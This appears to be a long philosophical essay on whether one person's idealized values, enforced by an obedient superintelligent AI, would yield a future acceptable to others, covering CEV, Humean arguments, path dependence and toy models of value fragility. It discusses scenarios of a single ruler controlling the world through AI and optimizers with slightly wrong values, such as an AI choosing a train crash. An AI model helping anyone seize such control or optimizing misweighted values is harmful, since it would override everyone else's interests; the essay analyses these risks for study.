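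Indifference to outsiders may be a more likely problem than cruelty, because it takes no unusual psychology. Another commenter feared a ruler who keeps the limited moral concern that most people already have. If he doesn't care about some group, he will let its members suffer because he never checks on them, or because letting them suffer is slightly more efficient or more pleasing to him. Habryka replied that someone completely indifferent to a kind of being would have no reason to create one.

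That seems right when the controller has no use for the beings he doesn't care about, but people often want things that come with such beings. The commenter's best example was a ruler who loves natural environments and doesn't mind what happens to the animals in them. He might fill planets with real wilderness, where animals would have parasites and starve. The argument about the ideal cow doesn't help here, because this ruler wants the forest itself, not a product that an AI could make in a better way. He would spare the deer only if he cared about them enough to accept a less authentic forest.

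### Habits that outlast their purpose

Habryka's case also assumes that a ruler is ruthless only as a means to other ends. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #165*, an issue of his AI newsletter, doubts that this is still true of someone like Putin. He argues that means become ends over time, because it is efficient for brains at our level of ability to start wanting whatever has usually worked. This is as if the man in Yudkowsky's example had come to want his sister to take penicillin whether or not she was ill. In the expected utility formula, crushing rivals would have become part of U, the ruler's terminal values. Showing him that he is perfectly safe changes only P, so he would still want to crush them.

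When a commenter raised a similar worry, Habryka replied that ordinary moral reflection works against such habits, because people get bored, imagine how things might have gone differently, and try not to attach importance to accidents of their own history. The commenter thought it quite plausible that rulers would instead defend their ruthlessness, since plenty of people come to value being ruthless.

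Another commenter proposed telling the two cases apart by asking whether the person would still want the thing if it stopped feeling good. People stop watching a film they aren't enjoying, but parents look after their children even when it is miserable. The commenter thought lording it over others was more like watching films, so a ruler might give it up if he could get the same feeling, or a stronger one, without any victims. But the commenter would rather not bet the fate of the world on this, and Habryka doubted that most people would settle for the feeling alone.

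Mowshowitz prefers to ask whether the ruler favours happiness over suffering even for people who aren't his subjects and can do nothing for him, and even when their happiness lowers his own relative position. He thinks the answer is probably no for Putin as he is now. He is more hopeful about what would happen if Putin actually completed the process of reflection, but he suspects that optimists are projecting, expecting other people to realize what they would realize themselves.

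### The May 2026 reply

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* disagrees with Habryka mainly about how common bad idealized values are. It reads Habryka as considering two possibilities: with godlike knowledge and nothing to fear, either everyone would become benevolent, or everyone except a few rare "CEV-monsters" would. On this view, Putin is probably fine because he doesn't seem exceptional enough to be one of the few. The author accepts that reasoning but thinks the monsters aren't rare, guessing that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others even with no strategic reason to do so. They also expect such people to be more common among the powerful, because people rising to power get many chances to gain by hurting someone, and kind people turn some of those chances down.

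The reply also describes people who would ruin everything we value, for themselves as well as for others. One might decide that death gives life meaning and that intelligence brings misery, and so make everyone mortal and of average intelligence. Another might conclude that the surest way to end suffering is to end life. A third might make a mistake while editing his own mind, and lose his human qualities but keep his power. Habryka's essay barely addresses this group, which is a real gap because its members could be kind by temperament.

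The author thinks that people tend to keep the character they have. Good people want to stay good and might use new tools to become better, while someone who doesn't care about others sees no reason to start. The outcome may also depend a lot on what happens first. In the reply's example, Hitler hardcodes his ideology only if he gains control over his own mind before anything else. If he learns economics and sociology first, he drops his antisemitism and erases everyone's memory of the embarrassment. But requiring knowledge first isn't enough, because someone who reasons badly will misread what he learns, and learning to reason better is already a change to his mind. The author would therefore rather extrapolate the values of a group. The good members might choose well for everyone, and the callous ones might not object as long as nobody bothered them.

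The range of 5% to 50% is based on very little evidence, and commenters offered lower figures. One guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the share might reach 10% among those who come to hold supreme power. An increase like that can turn a modest disagreement about ordinary people into a very large one about rulers. It multiplies the odds by 11, and if power had the same effect on the author's figures, 5% would become 37% and 50% would become 92%.

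Another commenter doubted that enjoying cruelty, as opposed to being willing to use it, helps people gain power. Baseball players have to run, but someone who loves running will probably choose another sport. A politician who likes hurting rivals puts effort into it that could have gone into winning, and gets a reputation that makes allies hard to find. A third commenter separated cruelty that grows with the population from cruelty that doesn't. They could just about believe that 5% or more of people would take revenge on their enemies, or even on a whole class of people, and otherwise run a decent world. They put the share who would want suffering on a vast scale at under 5%.

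### What the acceptability claim needs

Even people who agree on these probabilities can disagree about what to do. On a scale where extinction is 0, suppose the controller's world has a probability p of being good and worth G, and is otherwise bad and worth −B. It is a better bet than extinction when

pG > (1 − p)B, or B/G < p/(1 − p)

In the comments, Habryka put his confidence about Putin at over 90%. At exactly 90%, extinction is better only if the bad world is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. Thane Ruthenis, one of his critics in the thread, thought a world under Putin was a worse bet than extinction.

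Some people would set B very high. One commenter would prefer no future at all to a new paradise in which a single person suffers the longest torture that physics allows. Habryka thinks views like this are confused. He asked another commenter to imagine a wonderful life with a tenth of a second of torture every ten thousand years, which most people would presumably accept. The commenter replied that this treats a long torture as just many short ones, and assumes that we can add up good and bad across moments and people. I would accept the tenth of a second, but I would also be the one enjoying the other ten thousand years, whereas Bob gets nothing from the paradise.

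The acceptability claim also requires more than a world that is better than extinction. Most other people have to judge the controller's world good, and Carla's world is better than extinction but good only by her own standards. For others to judge his world good, the controller has to want large numbers of other people to exist and do well, at least slightly and for their own sake. He must also not want anything that causes suffering on a similar scale, whether or not he cares about the suffering. Both conditions must still hold after he reflects on his values.

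By other people's standards, he can be wrong about nearly everything else. He can keep his religion, prefer order to liberty, reserve the best planets for his own descendants and put up statues of himself on the others. Ana would never have chosen Ben's quiet communities, but she rates his world at 80. The near-coincidence claim requires much more, because the controller would have to end up agreeing with almost everyone about all of these things.

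## The case that different starting points lead to different ends

By reflecting, a person can discover that his plan won't get him what he wants, or that two of his aims conflict. But according to a tradition that goes back to the philosopher David Hume, reflection can't give him a new aim that doesn't come from desires he already has. If that is right, two people could learn every relevant fact, remove every contradiction from their thinking and still want incompatible worlds.

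### The Humean argument

Every chain of reasoning starts somewhere. Someone who concludes that she should give to a famine charity may be relying on the judgment that suffering is bad. If you ask her why it is bad, she might offer a further reason, but eventually she will reach something she simply accepts. Gibbard (2007) points out in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* that even philosophers who stress reasoning have often thought that it must rest on such intuitions.

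The facts don't supply these starting points. Gibbard follows G. E. Moore, who argued a century earlier that two people could agree about everything in empirical science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not be ignorant, illogical or confused about the concepts. Gibbard explains that questions about what we ought to do are about what to do and how to feel, not how things are. Suppose a man helps a stranger because he thinks he ought to. A complete biological account of him would include that thought, but not whether the thought is correct.

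Full information would give everyone the same probabilities, the P in the expected utility formula, but it would leave each person's terminal values, the U, unchanged. Consistency does constrain U, but only within one person. Ana's preferences have to be consistent with each other, but they don't have to be consistent with Ben's.

Requiring someone's values to be consistent rules out little, because no test of consistency could pass a set of values and fail its exact opposite. Suppose Ana rates a joyful world above an empty one, and an empty one above a world of torment. Multiplying all her ratings by −1 reverses every preference but leaves them exactly as consistent as before. The rule "if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C" still holds when every comparison points the other way. The standard rules for choosing between gambles also still hold.

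This establishes only that such a mind is possible. Real people don't get their values at random, and a Humean can accept that most of them would end up fairly close together after reflection. But that would be because they started close together, not because reason required it. If the Humean argument works, reason doesn't guarantee the agreement that Smith and Parfit hoped for, and how far people would agree depends on what they happen to be like.

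### The ideally coherent Caligula

In 1999 Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. The philosopher Sharon Street discussed this example ten years later in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*.

None of the usual corrections works on Caligula. Learning economics might change the mind of a dictator who blames a minority for his country's troubles, but Caligula knows that his victims have done nothing wrong. He also knows exactly how much pain he causes, and that pain is why he hurts them. Unlike Fred, who was ashamed of his hatred, he is content with his. His aims don't conflict either. He will sit through a dull dinner with a senator if he needs the senator's help with executions. A thousand years of study would make him better at causing pain but give him no reason to stop.

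Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics". The one in her title comes from Parfit, who described a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This man's life is hard to imagine in detail. If he starts to care when Tuesday arrives, then, as Street notes and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) repeats, his earlier selves are practically at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make sure that it suffers. Caligula is easier to imagine because what he wants doesn't change from day to day.

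A moral realist thinks that some things matter whatever anyone wants, and so would say that Caligula is wrong however well his desires fit together. On this view, the fact that torture hurts is a reason not to do it, and Caligula fails to respond to that reason. In *Normativity*, Parfit defends this use of "matter" against R. M. Hare, who held that we say things matter to express our concern for them. Parfit believes the word has another sense, which Hare did not understand, in which suffering matters whatever anyone wants.

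Constructivists think things are valuable only from the point of view of someone who already values things. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden, 2018) describes two constructivist camps, which disagree about Caligula. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks that reasoning about what to do commits anyone who does it to certain moral duties, so Caligula is wrong by the standards of his own reasoning. Street thinks that reasoning as such commits us to hardly anything, and that a person's reasons depend on their "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". On her view, Caligula has no reason to spare his victims. The rest of us can have excellent reasons to stop him, but those reasons come from our own starting points.

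Many people hear this as a misuse of the word "reason". According to a commenter on the blog of exapologist (2013), part of Street's answer is that we should set aside our intuitions about language when we consider the case. That seems fair, since what we should call Caligula's mistake is a separate question from whether he would ever correct it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, similarly grants that realism about value may be easy to establish, but adds that this kind of realism is not all that realists have wanted. Caligula might agree that cruelty has the property of being bad and still be just as keen on it.

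The choice of a controller depends on whether more thought would lead Caligula to see the reason he is missing and act on it. In the discussion under *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of realism. The first holds that everyone's idealized attitudes always converge on what is truly valuable, while the second allows that they sometimes don't, so Caligula could be wrong forever. A realist of the first kind has to explain how people detect moral truths, and Gibbard finds nothing in the biological picture of human beings that would let them do so. He adds that science also rests on intuitions about which conclusions the evidence justifies, so the puzzle may not be special to morality. That partly answers the objection to realism, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect Caligula to reform.

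### Choosing how to idealize someone

Caligula is simple because his values are settled before he starts to reflect. *On the limits of idealized values* compares human beings with a similarly simple robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot for its goals. If you made Clippy far more intelligent, you could look in the slot to check that its values hadn't changed. People have no such slot, and their values, beliefs and habits are tangled together. Idealization is supposed to turn this tangle into something definite, so there is no separate record of what people really valued to check the result against.

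Even making a person consistent involves a choice. One of Carlsmith's characters prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap her holiday tickets each time, so she keeps losing money as she goes round in a circle. She can become consistent by giving up any one of the three preferences, but consistency doesn't determine which. If she gives up the first, her favourite is San Francisco. If she gives up the second, it is Los Angeles, and if she gives up the third, it is New York.

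Ideal advisor theories leave such matters to an advisor, the person's fully informed self. Connie Rosati criticized these theories in a 1995 paper that Norlin (1995) reviewed. The advisor has to empathize with your friends to know what they feel when you freely point out their faults. If you have no empathy, the advisor has acquired an emotional capacity that you lack, and you may not care what it wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would.

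The same difficulty arises for anyone who hopes that full information would reform Caligula. Perhaps nobody could vividly grasp another person's pain without feeling sympathy. The procedure would then reform him, but by giving him a new emotional capacity, not just by correcting his beliefs. Or perhaps he could fully grasp the pain and enjoy it all the more.

Rosati also doubted that one advisor could compare very different lives. Choosing an ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but someone choosing between sympathetic attention to others and determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives, she argued, would have no personality of its own from which to prefer either. Norlin doesn't think she proved that such an advisor is impossible. He suggests asking instead what a person would want if she knew everything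 she was capable of knowing. The advisor would then be recognizably the same person, but a controller who can't understand other people's pain would still not understand it.

Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting people's ideals about what sort of person to be as part of what motivates them. A callous man who would like to be kind could then have a kind advisor. But someone who is happy to be callous would not get a kind advisor this way, and people can also have ideals that conflict. Carlsmith asks why a wish about your desires should override the desires themselves, when both are just things you want.

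Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, think that one person's extrapolated volition escapes some of these problems because it has less to do. An ideal advisor theory has to define what is good for someone, so it must give a plausible answer in every case, whereas an AI only needs a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good for them. They test this against four objections that Sobel raised in 1994. One is that a person's idealized views would change over time, leaving a "discordant chorus" of advisors with no obvious way to choose among them. Two others concern an advisor who lives each possible life in turn, with amnesia in between, and then remembers them all at once, which might distort its judgment of those lives or drive it mad. The fourth is that the advisor might be so used to perfection that it would think the ordinary person better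 off dead.

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament. The AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of these versions then vote and trade with one another. This lets them reach a decision without anyone needing amnesia, though the fourth objection may still apply. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that someone has to select the members carefully, because if most possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad". For a controller, this selection could matter more than the debate itself.

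Selecting members would be easier if everyone agreed on what counts as a distortion. Walden describes a man called Igor, who challenges someone to a duel over an insult. Igor grew up in a culture of honour, and its norms not only make him want to fight but also affect what he notices, which acts look cowardly to him and which responses never occur to him. A designer could treat all this as a bias and remove it before Igor starts to reflect, or treat it as part of who Igor is. Igor might end up wanting a very different world depending on which the designer chose.

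Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure for idealizing a person's values. You could look for one that is best regardless of anyone's attitudes, but facts alone don't give us a reason to judge when calm rather than when agitated. You could use the procedure the person now favours, but he may be torn between several, or may favour one that would keep him ignorant. Or you could use the procedure his idealized self would favour, which is circular unless you already know how to idealize him. A procedure that turns someone into a paperclip maximizer could easily leave him convinced that it had shown him the truth, so Carlsmith thinks such approval is too easy to produce to justify a procedure.

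A commenter on the essay instead proposed small steps, each of which the person approves before taking it. That would stop most brainwashing at the first step. But the commenter conceded that even simple improvements can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and many small shifts could add up to a large one.

### The same person with two endings

Suppose a controller, Elena, gives a stranger's well-being half the weight of her own (w = 0.5). She is about to read two books. One is a long, truthful account of life in extreme poverty. The other, which Carlsmith imagines, is a novel that turns its readers into egoists even though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors.

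The account moves w halfway towards 1, unless w is below 0.3, in which case Elena finds the account sentimental and w does not change. The novel halves w, unless w is above 0.7, in which case she finds the novel shallow and w does not change.

| Order of reading | Start | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, then novel | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Novel, then account | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

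Both Elenas have read the same books and know the same facts, and neither contradicts herself. But if each could give up one unit of her own well-being to bring a stranger two, the first would do it, because 2 × 0.75 is more than 1, and the second would not, because 2 × 0.25 is less than 1. Rereading the books widens the gap. The first Elena rises to 0.875 after the account and is still bored by the novel, while the second falls to 0.125 after the novel and still finds the account sentimental. If they kept rereading forever, the first would approach complete impartiality and the second complete selfishness.

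I made up the numbers, but people may well dismiss arguments in roughly this way. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work Gibbard discusses, argues that in moral reasoning we mostly act like lawyers defending a conclusion we have already reached.

Elena could also end up with different values depending on when she can edit her own emotions, and Arbital lists "self-modification ability" among the improvements that CEV gives people. Suppose she reads the account first and the pity keeps her awake. If she can already adjust her feelings, she might turn her pity down so she can sleep. If that takes w below 0.3, the account will seem sentimental in the morning and she will see no reason to restore the pity. If she has to finish both books before she can edit anything, she might keep the pity and remove her envy of a rival.

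### Correcting for the order

A fully informed Elena would also know about order effects. Most people would be unhappy to learn that their deepest values depended on which book they happened to read first. She would probably distrust both results and keep thinking until she found values she would reach by any route.

This reply addresses much of the path dependence. Elena could have thousands of copies of herself read everything in different orders and moods, then compare notes. Anything that depended on the weather, or on what one copy had for breakfast, would stand out, and she could discard it.

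If the copies still disagreed about something important, Elena would need a rule for combining their views. Averaging the two endings in the table, 0.75 and 0.25, would give 0.5, which is what she believed before she opened either book. She could hold a vote, or keep only what all the copies accept. She could side with the copies who read the account first because they seem nicer, but she would be judging that by her current values. If the Humean is correct, there is no right answer she could check the result against, as there is when an accountant adds the same figures in a different order and gets a different total.

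It also matters when Elena learns about order effects. If she learns about them in advance, she can plan for them. If she learns about them only at the end, she may just feel lucky, whether she became kinder because she read the poisonous novel later or harder because she read it first.

Even if the reply succeeded completely, it would remove only path dependence. Caligula could send out copies of himself and find that they all came back cruel, whatever they had read. His idealized values would be stable, which would make living under him worse.

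### What "close to humanity's" could mean

If Elena has several idealized selves, there are several answers to whether her idealized values are close to humanity's. Humanity's idealized values can vary too, because the AI has to idealize billions of people and then combine the results. Suppose that, depending on how it does this, humanity ends up with a weight of 0.7 or 0.4 on strangers. The kinder Elena could be as close as 0.05 to humanity, and the harder one as far away as 0.45. Two people who chose different procedures could therefore give opposite answers about her without either making a mistake.

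A defender of near-coincidence can avoid this by claiming that all reasonable procedures give similar results for both Elena and humanity. If they all put both between 0.65 and 0.75, it would hardly matter which procedure the AI used. Carlsmith thinks that some patterns like this are likely. He doubts that any remotely plausible idealized version of himself would want to eat bricks or torture cats, and he might reasonably prefer the world any of these versions would create to the one he would create without reflecting.

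That gives more support to the acceptability claim, which can be true even if the endings vary widely, as long as the worst of them is decent. But Carlsmith is talking about selves that grew out of his own psychology. Other people would have good reason to care which of Elena's possible selves they lived under.

### Agreement by overwriting

A designer who wanted people to agree could always choose a stronger procedure. Suppose it moves everyone some fraction k of the way from their own starting point to a target that the designer has picked:

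end = (1 − k) × start + k × target

Two people who start at 0.9 and −0.8, where a negative weight means wanting strangers to suffer, are 1.7 apart. The procedure multiplies that gap by 1 − k, so they finish 0.17 apart if k is 0.9 and agree completely if k is 1. The gap would shrink by the same amount whether the designer picked perfect kindness, perfect selfishness or perfect malice as the target.

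So agreement at the end of a procedure is poor evidence for near-coincidence until we know how much of that agreement the procedure produced. You could run the same people through a version with a different target and see whether they converge on it equally well. Carlsmith considers a related test, on which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who can convince you of anything rightly fails this test. But growing up somewhere also fails, because you would have become attached to a different hometown if you had been born there, and hardly anyone thinks of that as brainwashing. The egoist novel passes, since it works only because of what it says. There may be no sharp line between persuading people and overwriting them, although a procedure with k close to 1 clearly overwrites them.

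If a machine replaced Caligula's love of suffering with kindness, everyone in Rome would be safer, and using it might be the right thing to do. But this wouldn't show that his own idealized values would approximate humanity's, because the kindness would be the designer's. If Caligula controlled an obedient AI, it would also need his permission to use the machine, and he would refuse because he can see what it would do to his plans.

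## How similar values must be for one set to replace another

Two people can finish reflecting with different values and still be happy to live in each other's ideal worlds, as Ana would be in Ben's, or they can agree about nearly everything and find each other's ideal worlds worthless. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers the common argument that we should fear AI because an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future. He asks why the same argument doesn't give you reason to fear other people, since nobody else's values exactly match yours.

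### Why slightly wrong values might ruin everything

The argument rests on value fragility, the thesis that strongly optimizing for slightly wrong values loses nearly everything that matters. Yudkowsky, who proposed it in 2009, gave examples of futures missing a single human value. Without boredom, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. Without concern for contact with reality, everyone might live inside machines that supply pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, a civilization could thrive with nobody there to enjoy it.

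According to Carlsmith, the closest thing to a formal argument for this is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a university department that tries to maximize its number of publications. Its research improves at first. Then its members flood journals with variations of the same paper, and the number of publications keeps rising while the research gets worse.

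In "extremal Goodhart", two sets of values agree closely about the options people normally face, but may disagree about the far larger set of options that a very powerful optimizer searches. If they do disagree there, you can't infer from a world's being the best possible by one set of values how good it is by the other. You should then expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which for most people isn't good at all.

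Suppose one person values x units of novelty at x, and another values them at x − x²/20 because too much novelty wears her out. At 2 units, their scores are 2 and 1.8, and they might never notice that they disagree. At 40 units, which the first person would choose, their scores are 40 and −40.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks moral systems agree on familiar cases but diverge at the extremes. They all had to fit the same familiar cases, so they all recommend giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. At the extremes, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares the systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland. It doesn't matter which train you take along that stretch,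 but afterward the lines split and end up on opposite sides of the map.

Even friends and like-minded people can disagree about which futures are valuable. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or pleasant lives inside experience machines, and by Yudkowsky's standards their ideal futures may be worth almost nothing. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first group would aim for bliss and the second for an empty universe. Even the classical utilitarians might split into factions over slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' futures as a waste.

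Carlsmith also considers the argument's extreme conclusion, that the only safe dictator would be you at this very moment. You would have to distrust everyone else, and even your future self, because reading a book or having indigestion might change your values slightly. He doesn't believe this, and he thinks many people would create futures far better than a universe of paperclips. But he says that avoiding the conclusion requires a further claim, such as that people converge on reflection, and that nobody had properly defended that claim.

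An argument probably overstates how much small differences in values matter if it implies that the person you were before lunch would ruin the universe by the standards of the person you are after lunch. It could still be right about some small differences. How much a difference matters depends on how people's values are structured and which outcomes are possible, as three toy models show. The numbers in the models are only illustrative.

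### When values add up

In the first model, a possible world is a long list of features, and each person gives every feature a weight. A world's score is the sum of each feature's weight times its amount, so the scoring is linear. Everyone's weights have a shared part, s, and a personal part, p, which is unrelated to anyone else's:

v = 0.8s + 0.6p

Here s and each person's p are lists of weights with length 1, and v also has length 1 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The correlation between two people's values is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, since their personal parts are uncorrelated.

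The controller's resources are limited, so suppose that the list of amounts can also have a length of at most 1. He does best by matching the amounts to his own weights, which gives him a score of 1. Anyone else scores the same world at 0.64, or 64% of what they could have reached as the controller.

If the AI instead optimizes for the average of a very large number of people's values, the personal parts cancel out and only the shared part remains. Everyone then gets 80% of their own best possible world. The controller gets 20 percentage points less than if the AI optimized for the controller's values alone, and everyone else gets 16 more.

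This model supports the acceptability claim, because everyone gets a good world. The near-coincidence claim is false in it, because more than a third of what people could have had depends on who is in charge. The loss grows gradually as values diverge. At a correlation of 0.95, other people get 95% of what they could have had, and at 0.1 they get 10%.

But the model assumes that one person's private wishes don't conflict with another's. If two people each want above all to be in charge, their personal parts point in opposite directions, and the correlation falls to 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If the shared part were small enough, the correlation would be negative, and each would rather have nothing at all than the other's ideal world.

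Linear scoring is another strong assumption. It implies that someone with 1% of the universe's resources scores only 1% as high as they would with all of them. Many people's wishes may be easier to satisfy. If a person's score is r/(r + 0.001), where r is their share of the resources, then 1% gives them about 91% of their maximum score. A controller who wanted to keep nearly everything for himself could still satisfy such people with a very small share of the resources, if he cared to.

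### What the world allows

The controller's choice also depends on which combinations of good things are possible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of two value systems that care about the same two things in different proportions. One scores a world at 2a + b, and the other at a + 2b. Suppose a is happiness, b is beauty, and someone with the first set of values is in control.

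| Possible combinations | What the controller picks | What the other person gets, as a share of their best |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 of each, with no trade-off | a = 1, b = 1 | 100% |
| Rounded trade-off: a² + b² = 1 | a = 0.89, b = 0.45 | 80% |
| Straight trade-off: a + b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | 50% |
| Straight trade-off that favours beauty: 1.99a + b = 1.99 | a = 1, b = 0 | 25% |

These two people disagree by the same amount in every row. Where there is no trade-off, the other person loses nothing from the disagreement. In the last row, they lose three quarters of what they could have had, because the controller chooses a world with no beauty.

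But in that row the controller is nearly indifferent between the two worlds. He scores a world of all happiness at 2 and a world of all beauty at 1.99, while the other person scores them at 1 and 3.98. If he gave the other person's score even 0.4% of the weight he gives his own, he would switch to all beauty. A slightly considerate controller would therefore avoid some of the worst losses from disagreement.

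Cross and colleagues prove a general result about people who care about all the same things. If a world can't have more of one of those things without having less of another, then some set of values that counts them all as good has that world, or one as close to it as you like, as its ideal. In their example, a restaurant AI cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are, but some weightings of the two lead it to serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction.

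This is a problem for anyone who infers shared ideals from a shared human psychology. If everyone cares about the same things, a competent controller will take any opportunity to get more of all of them, but may not balance them in a way others would like. But the theorem shows only that a bad weighting exists, and most people's weightings may be far from it. One person's ideal world can be the worst possible by another's standards only if the set of possible worlds also has an unusual shape.

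The controller may also leave out something that other people care about. Neth studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every good thing uses some resources. If an optimizer ignores some of these goods, it ends up reducing each ignored good to its lowest possible level, because the resources it uses could go towards the things the optimizer optimizes for.

In Neth's example, true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The possible worlds satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness produces a total of 4.25, with no beauty. That is a large loss for people who start with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small improvement for people who start with 2 of each, a total of 4.

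The damage is limited here because beauty can't go below zero. The loss could be far larger for an ignored quantity that can fall far below zero, such as other people's well-being, since their lives can be worse than nothing. But the model assumes that lowering an ignored quantity always frees up resources, which doesn't seem true of pain. Torturing people takes effort, so an indifferent controller would do it only if their suffering came with something he wanted, as it does for the ruler who loves wilderness.

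### When values multiply

The second model treats a good world as something that needs many parts at once. Its value is the product of 20 features, each of which is 1 if the controller gets it right by another person's standards and 0 if he doesn't. He has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that he gets all 20 right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So two people who agree on an average of 95% of the features have a 64% chance of finding each other's ideal worlds worthless. If the features added up instead, the same agreement would give each of them 95% of what they wanted. To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 right, the controller would need about a 99.5% chance of getting each one right.

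This is the simplest form of value fragility, and it supports the view that different starting points lead to ideal worlds that others would find terrible, or at least empty. In this model, the acceptability claim is true only if the near-coincidence claim is nearly true.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the essay before *Convergence and Compromise*, similarly argues that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes. A future could be peaceful and rich but still miss most of that value because its inhabitants got one important thing wrong. For example, it might be full of digital minds that they wrongly believe can't suffer.

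*Convergence and Compromise* points out that a narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are everywhere because engineers were trying to build them. A controller would also be trying to build something, with far better help than any engineer has had. But aircraft engineers agree about what counts as flying, whereas the controller would be aiming at his own ideal world. Expert help in reaching Carla's ideal world would only make it more certain that Ana didn't get hers.

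Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that small errors in values usually do so much harm. Carlsmith notes her objection that Yudkowsky's examples involve a rather special kind of small error, in which a value disappears completely. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. Someone who learned what faces look like by seeing thousands of them wouldn't make that mistake. They might draw the nose slightly too long, but the face would still be good.

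We can put Grace's objection into the second model by reducing how much value a wrong feature removes. Suppose a wrong feature halves the value of the world instead of destroying it. The expected value is then 0.975²⁰, or about 60% of the best possible. If each wrong feature removes only a tenth of the value, the expected value is about 90%. The values still multiply, but people can disagree about several features and still mostly like each other's worlds.

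Her objection seems stronger for a human controller than for an AI. People learn what a good life looks like by living among other people, and very few would forget that someone has to be conscious to enjoy it. But Carlsmith's friends have thought about contact with reality and decided that it doesn't matter for its own sake. If someone else thinks a life of illusion is worthless, then getting this one feature wrong would, in their view, remove all the value, even though both sides may be thoughtful and humane.

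The model also assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, someone who agrees with you about ten difficult questions is more likely to agree about the eleventh. In the extreme case, the controller gets either everything right or everything wrong, so with the same accuracy on each feature, he has a 95% chance of getting everything right. This clustering makes the average controller look better, but it doesn't help anyone who gets a controller from the wrong cluster.

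### One disagreement in the wrong place

Counting agreements can also mislead because some disagreements matter much more than others. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that sets two switches at a railway junction. People score the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. If the AI agrees about the first three but gives the crash a score of 1, it will choose the crash even though it has the right values for three of the four settings.

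There is a proof that a powerful optimizer following one set of values can bring about the worst world according to another, even if the two sets agree almost everywhere. Suppose the possible worlds lie along a line, with a curve above it showing how good each one is. A second curve matches the first except for a very thin spike at the worst world, which makes that world the best one on the second curve. The spike can be as narrow as you like, but a powerful enough optimizer following the second curve will find it.

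A survey of people's moral opinions could therefore show overwhelming agreement and still miss the disagreement that mattered. But the proof doesn't establish how likely a spike is, and Cross and colleagues say the one they constructed isn't very natural. The human equivalent would be someone who shares all your opinions except that he thinks the best possible universe is the one you consider the worst. People's values are usually more consistent than that. If someone ranks your worst world first, you would expect his views on less extreme cases to show signs of it.

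Another result gives more hope to defenders of the acceptability claim. If people consider many worlds perfect, it takes more disagreement to produce a complete disaster. Suppose there are 100 possible worlds and you regard 30 as perfect. A controller whose ideal world is certain to be your worst must disagree with you about at least 31, because he has to reject all 30 of your favourites and also favour the worst. If you regard none as perfect, a single disagreement can be enough. Someone who would be delighted with almost any peaceful, prosperous future is therefore in much less danger from a controller with odd tastes than someone who needs the future to be exactly right.

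### When a few people would do great harm

In the third model, it hardly matters how similar most people are. Suppose that 99% of people would create a world worth +1 to everyone else and that 1% would create a world worth −100, where an empty universe is worth 0. The expected value of a controller chosen at random is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The acceptability claim is true in this model, since almost anyone's idealized values would be fine for others, and 99 out of 100 possible controllers would create a good world. But a random controller is not a good bet, because the average result is slightly worse than extinction.

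As with the odds on Putin, a lot depends on how bad the harmful worlds would be. If they are 100 times as bad as the good ones are good, a random controller is worse than extinction once about 1% of people are harmful. If they are 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. If Habryka is right that hatred wouldn't grow with the universe, this ratio is small for nearly everyone and the third model is no longer frightening.

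The model is also very sensitive to how someone becomes the controller. If the harmful share is 2% among those likely to win power, the expected value falls from −0.01 to −1.02. Nobody knows what share of people would, after reflection, want vast suffering, and an estimate for the general population accurate to within a percentage point wouldn't be precise enough.

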